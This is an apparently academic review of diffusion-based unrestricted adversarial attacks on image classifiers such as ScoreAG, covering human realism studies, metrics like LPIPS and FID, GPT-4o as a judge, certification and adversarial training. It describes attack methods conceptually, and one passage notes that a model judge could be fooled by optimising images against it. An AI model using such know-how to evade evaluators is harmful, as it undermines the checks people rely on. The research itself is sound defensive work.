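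The study was large enough that its size doesn't explain the failed equivalence tests. Each attack's altered images received at least 2,500 ratings, and even the smallest gap, AdvPP's, is more than five times the margin.

A seventh study tested a method by Fangcheng Liu and colleagues that looks for the smallest change likely to fool networks it has no access to. The method comes from the same family as the winning entry in the 2021 ImageNet contest. Only 108 of its images (3.6%) fooled the classifier. Those 108 averaged −0.52, against 0.49 for real photographs, and also failed.

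More elaborate attacks weren't reliably more convincing. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, did about as well as ACA and better than DiffAttack. Fazlija and colleagues describe characteristic flaws in each diffusion-based attack. DiffAttack leaves unnaturally smooth textures and garbles written text, AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds, and ACA in effect produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals.

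The ranking calls for some caution because people rated only images that had fooled the classifier. AdvPP succeeded on 8% of the photographs, compared with 92% for Natural Color Fool, and its successes may have been on the photographs that needed the least change. A fairer comparison would use only photographs on which every attack succeeded, but including AdvPP would limit these to about 240 at most.

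The raters' standards also shifted with the images they saw. Real photographs averaged about 1.0 in the studies of the cruder attacks, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images and 0.72 alongside ACA's. People also spent longer on each image in those two studies, about 8 seconds instead of 6. Subtler edits seem to have made them more suspicious of real photographs too, so the gap between an attack's mean rating and that of the real photographs in the same study is more informative than the attack's rating alone.

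Zhang and colleagues had already found that people could usually spot AdvPP's changes. In their ImageNet test, participants saw pairs of pictures and tried to pick the altered one, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. They chose the original by mistake in 25% to 31% of AdvPP's pairs, depending on the strength of the attack, 17% of cAdv's and 3% of Natural Color Fool's. The images were made against an ordinary ResNet-50. The three attacks rank in the same order as in SCOOTER, although participants in this test could see the original, which makes an edit much easier to find.

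### Visible editing is not a change of class

SCOOTER's participants never said what the pictures showed, so the study tests only the realism condition in Fazlija and colleagues' definition, not the condition that the label stays the same. In one example, Natural Color Fool turned parts of a picture of a green lizard bright red. The editing is obvious, but the picture still shows a lizard.

The failure of all six attacks is therefore not evidence that their images no longer show their original classes. It does refute the claim, common in papers on these attacks, that people can't notice the changes. Labels are most needed for ACA, because it often shows the main object in an abstract form. Some of those images may no longer be recognisable, and realism ratings can't distinguish them from images that are ugly but still recognisable.

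SCOOTER didn't test ScoreAG. ScoreAG's human study used small CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary classifier and a question about class, whereas SCOOTER used full-size photographs, a robust classifier and a question about editing. ScoreAG's 94% and AdvPP's −0.52 therefore can't be compared directly, and nobody has shown whether ScoreAG's ImageNet pictures would pass the equivalence test.

### Automatic substitutes for human raters

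A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, mostly in payments to participants. Most papers instead report metrics that a computer can calculate, and Fazlija and colleagues compared several of these with their human ratings.

The FID is a Fréchet distance, so it compares the mean and covariance of two sets of features. SCOOTER's version takes the features from DINOv2, a newer network than the one used in the standard FID.

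| Attack | Mean human rating | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Altered images in the set | Altered images that GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 1,865 | about 240 | 29% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 1,329 | about 420 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 793 | about 1,270 | 61% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 696 | about 1,340 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 548 | about 910 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 147 | about 2,730 | 95% |

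The Fréchet distance ranked the attacks in the reverse order of their human ratings. Natural Color Fool, which people rated least convincing, scored best by a wide margin. It also had the best combined score across eight automatic measures, while AdvPP and ACA had the worst.

Differences in set size may explain part of this reversal. Fréchet distances tend to be larger for small sets, which give a poor estimate of the covariance and can't cover all the classes in the comparison set. Fazlija and colleagues used every image that fooled the classifier, so the sets ranged from about 240 images to more than 2,700, and ranking them by distance gives almost the same order as ranking them by size. The kernel distance, a related measure whose usual estimate doesn't have this bias, ranked SemanticAdv first and AdvPP second. But it ranked ACA and DiffAttack last, behind both of the attacks that people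 found least convincing. Equal set sizes would make the comparison fairer, but they wouldn't make either distance reliable.

Any comparison of attacks by FID risks using image sets of different sizes, because a more successful attack yields more images unless the researcher fixes the number.

Other measures compare each altered image with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including LPIPS and TOPIQ, a newer measure that uses a network's high-level features to determine which distortions matter most. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the raters' scores, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. TOPIQ agreed best with the raters overall. Its correlation was 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but only 0.10 to 0.14 for AdvPP, ACA and Natural Color Fool, and slightly negative for cAdv. LPIPS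 wasn't the best measure for any of the six attacks, and its correlation was at most 0.27 for every attack except SemanticAdv.

Noise in the human ratings must account for some of these low values. The 61 people who judged Natural Color Fool gave 3,050 ratings spread over 1,839 altered images, fewer than two per image, and no measure could predict averages of so few ratings well. But a shortage of ratings doesn't explain the low values for AdvPP. Its 241 images received about ten ratings each, and the best of the 15 measures still reached only 0.10.

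These results weaken one of the arguments for ScoreAG. Kollovieh and colleagues say its low LPIPS distances, especially in the variant guided by LPIPS, show that it preserves semantics. SCOOTER shows that LPIPS is a poor predictor of whether people think an image has been edited, and neither study tested how well it predicts a change of class.

### Language models as judges

Fazlija and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts pictures, to rate the images. They gave it one image at a time, with instructions based on those for the human participants, and it returned a number from −2 to +2. Rating nearly 3,000 images this way costs about $5.

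GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs. It flagged about nine in ten images from SemanticAdv, cAdv, Natural Color Fool and DiffAttack, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's average was −0.52. GPT-4o therefore detected obvious edits but failed on the subtlest ones, where researchers would most need its help. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only for preliminary screening, because an attack that GPT-4o detects is unlikely to fool people, but one it misses may still be obvious to them.

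Vision-language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the 29% may not hold for current ones. Anyone can check by running a newer model on AdvPP's images and comparing its answers with people's, because SCOOTER's images and ratings are public. The GPT-4o experiment also covered only visible editing, not whether a model can judge the true class. That ability matters for the 2026 attack by Song, Go and Jung, in which a language model checks that the main object is unchanged.

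A model judge could also be fooled by the images it scores, because it is a neural network and an image made to fool one network often fools others. If one judge becomes the standard, an attacker who knows this could include it in the optimisation, just as ScoreAG can include LPIPS. Occasional comparison with human answers would still be necessary to detect these failures.

### What a sufficient validation would measure

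Poursaeed and colleagues came close to a good test design. Their GAN attack alters either the style of a generated picture or its fine random detail. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images, which showed cars, cats and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms. The majority label matched the intended class for 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the detail-based ones. In a separate task, workers judged whether pictures were real or generated. They called 74.7% of the GAN's unaltered pictures real, compared with 74.3% of the detail-based adversarial images and 70.8% of the style-based ones.

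This design measures class and realism separately, and the unaltered pictures show how much of any problem comes from the generator rather than the attack. It has two gaps. Workers also judged 2,400 real photographs, but the paper doesn't report how many they called real, so readers can't tell how far the GAN's pictures fall short of photographs. The labelling task also left out the face dataset, where the true class was most at risk. When Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a gender classifier on those faces, they noticed that the attack sometimes made women's faces more masculine or removed men's beards, which changes the features people use to assign the class.

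For an attack like ScoreAG, raters should label a random sample of the images counted as successes in the benchmark, drawn after any increase in s_y. Each dataset and each type of classifier needs a separate sample, since attacks on robust classifiers may produce images that really do show the wrong class. Raters should have a "none of these" option and shouldn't know the intended class. They should also label the original images or, for synthesis, unguided images from the same generator. Researchers could then report the share of attempts that produced an image the classifier gets wrong and people get right, which a plain success rate doesn't measure.

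Adding images would help more than adding raters. The ScoreAG study collected 12,000 answers, 60 for each of its 200 images. With five raters per image, 12,000 answers would have covered 2,400 images, or 600 per group. The interval for 94% would then run from about 92% to 96% instead of 84% to 98%, and the interval for 70% would run from about 66% to 74%. Each label would be less certain, but five workers were enough for ordinary digits in Song and colleagues' study. Reporting how the votes split would show which images were ambiguous.

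Testing whether people can see the editing requires a separate experiment in which they rate the realism of altered and real images, with an equivalence margin chosen in advance. Neither class labels nor realism ratings would reveal that some of the content is missing. To test for that, raters would have to compare the original and altered pictures side by side and describe what had changed, which for the tiger shark would presumably include the fish.

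## Comparison with norm-bounded attacks on undefended classifiers

Human raters can judge whether an attack's images keep their class, but not whether the attack finds more errors than older methods or needs less computation to find them. Kollovieh and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal TMLR in 2024 and at the ICLR conference in 2026, compared ScoreAG with various other attacks on the same classifiers. Their main target was WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. They trained it without adversarial training, four times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

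The norm-bounded attacks used the usual limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 (2.5 for TinyImageNet). They include FGSM and two of its variants; APGD and its targeted version, APGDT; and Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs only the classifier's outputs. OnePixel changes a single pixel, and FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The unrestricted baselines are CAA, which combines edits such as colour changes and rotation; PPGD and LPA, which limit a perceptual distance; and DiffAttack.

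### Success rates near 100%

ScoreAG and ℓ∞ APGDT both reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, so their success rates can't show which is stronger. On ImageNet, Kollovieh and colleagues used only adversarially trained classifiers, because most attacks had already reduced the accuracy of undefended ones to 0%.

On four other undefended networks, tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, APGDT reduced accuracy to 0.00% in all eight tests. ScoreAG did so in six, with 0.16% as its worst result. LPA did almost as well, with a worst result of 0.30%. Only weaker attacks did much worse, such as FGSM, which left between 5% and 51% accuracy, and OnePixel, which left between 42% and 83%. Some of the results for the older attacks look like copying errors. Square has the same values under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits in all eight tests, and APGD does in seven, although the two limits allow different images.

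The main classifiers remained considerably more accurate under DiffAttack than under ScoreAG. Kollovieh and colleagues attribute this to DiffAttack using only the last few denoising steps. Image size may also matter, because DiffAttack relies on Stable Diffusion's encoder, which reduces a 32×32 image to a 4×4 grid unless the image is enlarged first.

Huang and Tang ran a similar comparison on undefended ImageNet networks. With full (white-box) access to a ResNet-50, PGD succeeded 94.4% of the time, DiffAttack 87.0% and their own diffusion-based attack, ScoreAdv, 97.6%. On Inception-v3, PGD was slightly ahead of ScoreAdv, at 94.2% against 93.4%. ScoreAdv had a clear advantage over PGD only in transfer. Its images made against the ResNet-50 fooled nine other networks 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 23.8% for PGD's. The small white-box differences may come from the settings, since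 most attacks in the ScoreAG team's ImageNet tests fooled ordinary classifiers every time.

### LPIPS distances

With success rates tied, Kollovieh and colleagues also compared how far each attack moved the images, as measured by LPIPS.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Limit | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|
| APGDT | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.17 |
| ScoreAG | none | 4.39 |
| APGDT | ℓ2 0.5 | 2.51 |
| FAB | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.36 |

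The paper doesn't state the scale of these numbers. LPIPS distances are normally below 1, so the authors must have multiplied them, and 1,000 seems the most likely factor. With that factor, the 65.64 for ℓ∞ APGDT on TinyImageNet would be a distance of 0.066, close to the 0.067 that *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports for an attack with the same limit on other images. The factor doesn't affect the ratios between attacks if it is the same for all of them.

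ScoreAG's LPIPS distance on CIFAR-10 is about a third of ℓ∞ APGDT's, but this is weak evidence of which attack can be subtler. APGDT keeps raising the loss after the classifier has made a mistake and usually ends at the edge of the ℓ∞ ball, so its LPIPS distance depends largely on the limit of 8/255. That limit is larger than most images need on an undefended classifier. Under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, APGDT's LPIPS distance falls to 2.51. ScoreAG's images at the benchmark's s_x of 48 also have a median ℓ2 distance of about 0.5, so at roughly equal ℓ2 distance, ScoreAG changes the image more as measured by LPIPS.

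FAB's distance is a twelfth of ScoreAG's because FAB is designed to find the smallest change. It fails slightly more often, leaving the four additional networks with between 0.1% and 4.8% accuracy. FAB looks like the better tool for making the least visible change to a CIFAR image.

On TinyImageNet the order of ScoreAG and ℓ∞ APGDT reverses, with LPIPS distances of 109.11 for ScoreAG and 65.64 for APGDT. The settings probably explain much of this. The TinyImageNet runs used an s_x of 16 instead of 48 and started s_y at 64 instead of 32, which weakened the pull towards the photograph and strengthened the push towards the wrong label. ScoreAG's distance rose by a factor of 25 between the two datasets. APGDT's rose by a factor of 5.4 although its ℓ∞ limit stayed the same, which shows how much the images themselves affect LPIPS.

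The variant with LPIPS guidance scores about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 44 on TinyImageNet, better than ℓ∞ APGDT on both, but this variant optimises the measure used to judge it. A fairer test would add the same LPIPS term to APGDT's loss, or judge all the attacks with a measure that none of them optimises.

The order of attacks can also change from one paper to another. In Huang and Tang's ImageNet test, DiffAttack had a lower LPIPS distance (0.169) than PGD (0.276), and a norm-bounded variant of FGSM had the lowest of the three (0.158). In ScoreAG's benchmark, however, DiffAttack does worse than the PGD attacks. LPIPS predicted human realism ratings poorly in SCOOTER, so small differences in LPIPS shouldn't decide which attack is better.

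### Running time

Kollovieh and colleagues measured the average time to make one adversarial image from an ImageNet photograph on an A100 graphics processor.

| Attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| APGD | 0.4 |
| LPA | 1.0 |
| APGDT | 1.9 |
| DiffAttack | 19.1 |
| Square | 36.0 |
| FAB | 74.4 |
| ScoreAG | 79.3 |
| ACA | 188.8 |

At these speeds, attacking 1,000 images takes 31 minutes with APGDT and 22 hours with ScoreAG. The shortest times are probably mostly overhead, because single-step FGSM took 0.45 seconds, longer than APGD.

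Attacks without a generative model can be slow too. Square needs many queries because it doesn't use gradients. FAB probably takes so long because its untargeted version computes a separate gradient for every class at each step, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. LPA is ScoreAG's strongest competitor, since it also works without a pixel norm, succeeds about as often on undefended networks and is about 80 times faster. A human study of LPA's images would show whether ScoreAG's extra computation helps it preserve the true class better.

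### Making the comparison fair

If one attack is allowed to change an image more than another, its higher success rate may reflect only that freedom. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, describes norm limits in vision research as a way to "handicap attacks and enable fair comparison". ScoreAG has no norm limit, so comparing it with norm-bounded attacks requires some other measure of how much each attack changed the image.

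*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides norm-bounded attacks into fixed-budget attacks, which do as much damage as possible within a distance limit, and minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. APGDT belongs to the first group and FAB to the second, so comparing their average distances directly is misleading.

To compare attacks fairly, AttackBench reruns a fixed-budget attack on each image with different limits on the size of the change. It doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one limit that fails and one that works. It then narrows the gap between them, using ten runs in all. The smallest working limits for all the images give a curve of robust accuracy against the size of the change, so attacks can be compared by whole curves instead of single points.

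One could do the same for ScoreAG by raising s_x for each photograph until the attack only just succeeds. This is probably possible on CIFAR-10, where raising s_x brought the images closer to their originals with almost no drop in the success rate.

The comparison also depends on how much computing time each attack gets. An attack that succeeds on a fifth of its attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. ScoreAG's benchmark allows repeated attempts with a larger s_y. APGDT could run 42 times from different starting points in the time ScoreAG needs for one ImageNet photograph.

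AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 passes through the classifier per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. On CIFAR images, ScoreAG takes 512 steps, with two gradient calculations in every step but the last. One attempt would therefore use 1,023 forward and 1,023 backward passes, or 2,046 in total, which slightly exceeds the budget before any retries. PGD has a usable image after every step and can stop at its first success, but ScoreAG has to finish removing the noise before it has an image to test.

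Counting passes through the classifier still understates ScoreAG's computation, because much of it takes place in the score network. *AdversariaLLM* proposes recording the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations. The operation count would include both networks and doesn't depend on the hardware.

Poor software or settings can also distort comparisons. In AttackBench's ℓ1 tests on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, where 100% means matching the best result of all the attacks combined. Another library's version scored about 26%, mainly because it restarted five times and used up its budget. Kollovieh and colleagues ran most of the older attacks from the Torchattacks library with its default settings. The Torchattacks version of APGD performed as well as the original in one of AttackBench's ℓ∞ tests, which gives no particular reason to doubt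 that part of their benchmark. Default settings could still make some of the other attacks look weaker than they are.

### What each kind of attack can establish

A fixed-budget attack such as APGDT is the right test for a claim like "this classifier is 70% accurate under any ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255", because it is quick and every success counts directly against the claim. A minimum-norm attack such as FAB estimates the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel each image. Since it may miss a smaller change, its result is an upper bound on the robust radius.

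ScoreAG and similar attacks can find errors that a norm-bounded test excludes, such as the tiger shark labelled a hammerhead. Fazlija and colleagues note that unrestricted attacks can get around certified defences and adversarial training for this reason, but these attacks lack any norm-based assurance that people won't notice the change. One confirmed example proves that an error exists, but an error rate is harder to establish because there is no agreed set of images over which to measure it.

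A certificate needs such a set, and randomized smoothing, one of the leading methods, shows how a norm provides it. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability of that label. As *RRISE* (2026) explains, Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

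R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

The proof works because changing the image by δ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by δ. When the shift is small, the old and new distributions overlap so much that the label's probability can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. This bound depends only on the length of δ, so it holds whatever the change looks like and whichever attack made it. If every CIFAR-10 test image had a certified radius of 0.5, the certificates would rule out roughly half of the images that ScoreAG makes at its benchmark value of s_x.

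Randomized smoothing can't certify a radius large enough to cover the shark image. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius it can certify at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation, even if every copy gets the same label. Covering ScoreAG's ℓ2 distance of 18.47 would take noise with a standard deviation almost five times the full range from black to white, which would hide the picture. Certification is also slow. *RRISE* puts the time for 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds each, which is longer than a ScoreAG attack takes, though the hardware may differ.

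The same ℓ2 result can also be used to certify robustness to ℓ∞-bounded changes. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes state-of-the-art ℓ∞ guarantees to this conversion. A change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR image but 13.9 on a 256×256 image, so the required ℓ2 radius grows quickly with image size.

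Certification doesn't require a norm on pixels. *TSS* (2020) certifies classifiers against changes in brightness and contrast, shifts, Gaussian blur and combinations of these. A few parameters describe each change, and the certificate covers a range of their values. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses a generator to define the permitted changes. It adds noise to the generator's input z instead of to the pixels, and certifies a norm-bounded region around z, which covers only images that the generator can make. The proof doesn't address whether those images keep the true class.

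ScoreAG's scale s_x can't serve as such a radius, because it is a weight and doesn't exclude any image. Kollovieh and colleagues describe certification as an open challenge for their approach because generation is random and the threat model has no bound.

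## What the attacks show about adversarial training

Adversarially trained classifiers still label most images correctly under norm-bounded attacks, so testing on them can reveal differences between attacks that don't show up on undefended networks. Kollovieh and colleagues ran ScoreAG's transformation attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers from three 2023 papers (Cui et al., Wang et al. and Peng et al.). Every classifier was much less accurate under ScoreAG than under APGDT, the stronger of the two norm-bounded attacks in the comparison.

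### Results on CIFAR-10

| Classifier | Norm in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGDT in that norm | Accuracy under ScoreAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | ℓ∞ | 92.16% | 68.43% | 47.69% |
| Wang, smaller network | ℓ∞ | 92.44% | 68.04% | 45.33% |
| Wang, larger network | ℓ∞ | 93.25% | 71.42% | 41.52% |
| Peng | ℓ∞ | 93.27% | 71.82% | 38.87% |
| Wang, smaller network | ℓ2 | 95.16% | 83.88% | 38.49% |
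| Wang, larger network | ℓ2 | 95.54% | 85.28% | 41.37% |

Among the ℓ∞ classifiers, Peng's is the best under APGDT and the worst under ScoreAG, where Cui's leads it by almost nine points. That gap is too large to be due to chance on a test set of 10,000 images.

The new ranking is less certain than the overall drop, because every classifier was attacked with the same fixed scales, s_x = 48 and s_y = 80, and the same s_y can have a stronger effect on one network than on another. For example, doubling all of a network's logits leaves its predicted labels unchanged but roughly doubles the gradient of log p(ỹ), which ScoreAG follows, while the network is confident in the right class. APGDT's loss is designed to be unaffected by such rescaling. Peng's classifier may therefore have come last partly because its outputs change more sharply with the input. Attacking each classifier at several values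 of s_y would test whether the ranking holds.

ScoreAG must also have changed many of these images more than it changed those for undefended networks. Wang's smaller ℓ2 classifier resisted APGDT on 83.88% of the images, and ScoreAG fooled it on 61.51%, so on at least 45% of the test set ScoreAG succeeded where APGDT had found no adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. Unless APGDT missed many such examples, ScoreAG changed most of these images by more than 0.5. On an undefended network, the same s_x kept the median distance at about 0.5. The push towards the wrong label probably fades only once the classifier is confident in that label, which takes a larger change when the classifier is robust.

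Kollovieh and colleagues attribute ScoreAG's higher success rate to its wider coverage of semantics-preserving adversarial examples. A simpler explanation is that ScoreAG changes each image more. Larger changes also make it more likely that some images no longer show their original class.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, the team attacked a Wide ResNet by Hadi Salman and colleagues and a deeper network by Peng and colleagues, using a standard set of 1,000 photographs.

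| Attack | Accuracy left, Salman | Accuracy left, Peng |
|---|---|---|
| APGDT, ℓ∞ up to 4/255 | 46.5% | 59.1% |
| CAA | 10.4% | 11.9% |
| DiffAttack | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| PPGD | 5.9% | 18.5% |
| ACA | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| ScoreAG | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| LPA | 1.6% | 8.8% |

LPA fools Salman's network on nine more photographs than ScoreAG does, a difference small enough to be chance. ScoreAG fools Peng's network on 47 more than LPA does. Unlike on CIFAR-10, the defences rank in the same order under every attack, with Peng's network the most robust.

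The collapse doesn't depend on diffusion models, since LPA, PPGD and CAA also cause it and have no generative model. CAA's colour changes and rotations rarely turn one kind of object into another, but they can be severe, and on CIFAR-10 its images had by far the largest LPIPS distances in the benchmark.

An attack's success also varies a lot between experiments. DiffAttack reduced the accuracy of Salman's network to 6.0%, but it fooled SCOOTER's adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 45% of the time.

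The query attack by Yuhang Chen and colleagues had a similar effect on four ImageNet networks with an older and weaker form of adversarial training. It cut their average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%, and the attacked images had an FID of 59.2, compared with 57.8 for the unmodified photographs. Adaptive-target guidance, which can add features of the other class, lowered accuracy only a little further, to 5.5%, and raised the FID to 67.8.

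### Errors outside the training norm

The drop in accuracy may occur because training against one norm leaves the classifier vulnerable to other changes, or because some attack images have changed class and the classifier is right to give them a new label. Both can happen in the same experiment, on different images.

There is good reason to expect adversarially trained networks to have real weaknesses, because their training objective covers only changes within the norm ball. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of such weaknesses in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and avoid the problem of changed classes by having people decide what each image shows. They took four ImageNet networks trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and searched for generated images that two of the networks would classify differently. One network might be confident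 that an image shows a lion, and the other that it shows a container ship.

The search adjusts 130 numbers, of which 128 are BigGAN's random input and two control the mixture of the classes. It tries 22 candidates per round, for up to 500 rounds, to reduce

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the two networks and A and B are the classes they should choose. This sum is small only when both networks are confident in different answers. The method needs no gradients, so a defence can't hide behind misleading ones.

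Ten people then chose between the two labels for each of 1,008 images. Each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made so that it and another network would choose different labels. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because any choice a person makes agrees with exactly one of the two networks. But the similar scores show that no network's categories were clearly closer to people's than the others' were. The majority vote of the other raters predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, so the images weren't simply ambiguous. Even on images where all ten people agreed, each network matched their choice only about half the time.

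Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used in the search. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

So adversarially trained networks make confident mistakes on images that people categorise consistently. The experiment can't show how many of ScoreAG's successes are mistakes of this kind. The raters also had no "neither" option, although some of the images were hard to describe.

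### Gradients that draw another class

The risk that an attack changes the image's true class is greater for adversarially trained classifiers than for undefended ones, because faint speckle no longer fools them and the attack has to change features that people also use. Zhang and colleagues found traces of the target digit in their MNIST attack images, which they attribute to the classifier's own ability to generate recognisable digits. That ability is much stronger after adversarial training.

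Visual counterfactual explanations also rely on this property. They are altered pictures that show what would have to change for a classifier to choose another class. If a picture of a horse is altered so that the classifier labels it "deer", a good counterfactual should look like a deer, while a good adversarial example should still look like a horse. Yet the methods for making them are nearly the same. DVCE, the method in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), guides a diffusion model towards the target class and adds a penalty on distance from the original, as ScoreAG does. According to *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), DVCE also gives the classifier the predicted clean image instead of the noisy one. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested a related choice in an earlier method, DiME,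 and found that guidance worked better when the classifier received noise-free images.

Augustin and colleagues had to prevent the process from settling on trivial changes without meaning, which are exactly what an attacker can use. Their solution was to bring in an adversarially trained classifier. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), which applies the method to images of the eye, describes how it works:

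1. Compute the gradient towards the target class for both the ordinary classifier and the robust one.
2. Project the robust gradient onto a cone around the ordinary one, so that the angle between them stays within a limit.
3. Use the projected gradient to guide the diffusion model.

DVCE adds a robust gradient from a second network to make sure the class really changes. The combined guidance still pushes the ordinary classifier towards the target, but through changes that people are more likely to recognise. When ScoreAG attacks an adversarially trained classifier, it doesn't need a second network because the classifier's own gradient is already robust.

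ScoreAG's class-conditional diffusion model offers some protection by pulling the picture towards its true class, whereas the model for the eye images received no class label. But a large enough s_y can overcome that pull, and the s_y of 80 used for robust CIFAR-10 classifiers is well above the 48 used in the human study.

Newer counterfactual methods show that changing an image's class doesn't require a robust classifier. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) finds the region that matters for the decision, removes part of the attack gradient, and uses a latent diffusion model to produce a realistic change. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) relies on the diffusion model to keep the image plausible while guidance moves it towards the target class. Successful counterfactuals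 also look realistic, so a realistic result from ScoreAG is no evidence that the class has stayed the same.

### How many class changes would explain the drop

If every image on which ScoreAG did better than APGDT had really changed class, those images would make up the share of ScoreAG's apparent successes shown in the following table.

| Classifier | Images misclassified under ScoreAG | Drop in accuracy from APGDT to ScoreAG | Share that must have changed class |
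|---|---|---|---|
| Cui, CIFAR-10 | 52.3% | 20.7 points | 40% |
| Peng, CIFAR-10 | 61.1% | 33.0 points | 54% |
| Salman, ImageNet | 97.5% | 44.0 points | 45% |
| Peng, ImageNet | 95.9% | 55.0 points | 57% |

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 28% of their network's failures at 8/255 invalid. If the same share of the failures of Peng's CIFAR-10 classifier under ScoreAG were invalid, removing those images would raise its accuracy from 38.87% to about 47%, still far below 71.82%. Class changes alone therefore probably don't explain the whole drop, but this can't be ruled out because ScoreAG probably makes larger changes than an attack limited to 8/255.

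Class changes could more easily account for the difference in ranking. The two classifiers would tie under ScoreAG if 14% of Peng's failures were class changes and none of Cui's were. Peng's is more robust against norm-bounded attacks, so following its gradients may well produce a clearer image of the target class.

People could separate the explanations by labelling the images that fooled each robust classifier. The classifier has made a real error if they choose the original class, whereas the attack has changed the image's class and produced a counterfactual if they choose the classifier's label. An image given any other label no longer has a clear class and should count towards neither explanation. Two hundred failures per classifier would be enough to detect a difference of 14 percentage points in the share of counterfactuals.

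Another set of images, made against an undefended network at the same ℓ2 distances, would show whether the robust gradients or just the size of the change is responsible. On ImageNet, the test would need classes that raters can easily tell apart, such as the eight Reznik and colleagues used, which include lion, race car and container ship.

### Training on unrestricted images

If the weaknesses are real, training on unrestricted adversarial images might repair them. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, using the GAN attack that alters the style or fine detail of a generated picture. They trained a classifier to recognize ten kinds of scene, using equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. They kept only the adversarial images that fooled the classifier within ten steps, to avoid unrealistic ones. They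 then compared this classifier with networks trained against other attacks.

| Training | Clean | Their GAN attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN images | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
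| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

The ordinary network's clean accuracy was 88.9%. Training on GAN images raised it slightly, while training on PGD images lowered it by almost eight points. AdvProp avoids that loss by using separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images.

In every column, a network trained against that attack has the highest accuracy. Training on GAN images gave broader protection, but the resulting network was 17 points less accurate against PGD than the PGD-trained one. Perceptual training also generalised well, but it lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was 5.1% under the spatial attack, which distorts a picture's geometry. This again suggests real weaknesses outside the training norm.

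The 39.4% is an upper bound, since a stronger norm-bounded attack such as AutoAttack could lower it. Poursaeed and colleagues also report that on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.5% and accuracy under their own attack rose from 0% to 76.4%.

Poursaeed and colleagues didn't get the same benefit from the 2018 GAN attack by Song and colleagues. Training on its images raised accuracy under that attack from 13–16% to about 85% on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points. They blame the drop on the quality of the images. Wrong labels may have contributed too, because people had rejected the intended class far more often for the 2018 images than for the newer ones.

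Dai and colleagues found a similar trade-off on MNIST, where training on AdvDiff images gave better resistance to AdvDiff than PGD training did, but far less resistance to PGD.

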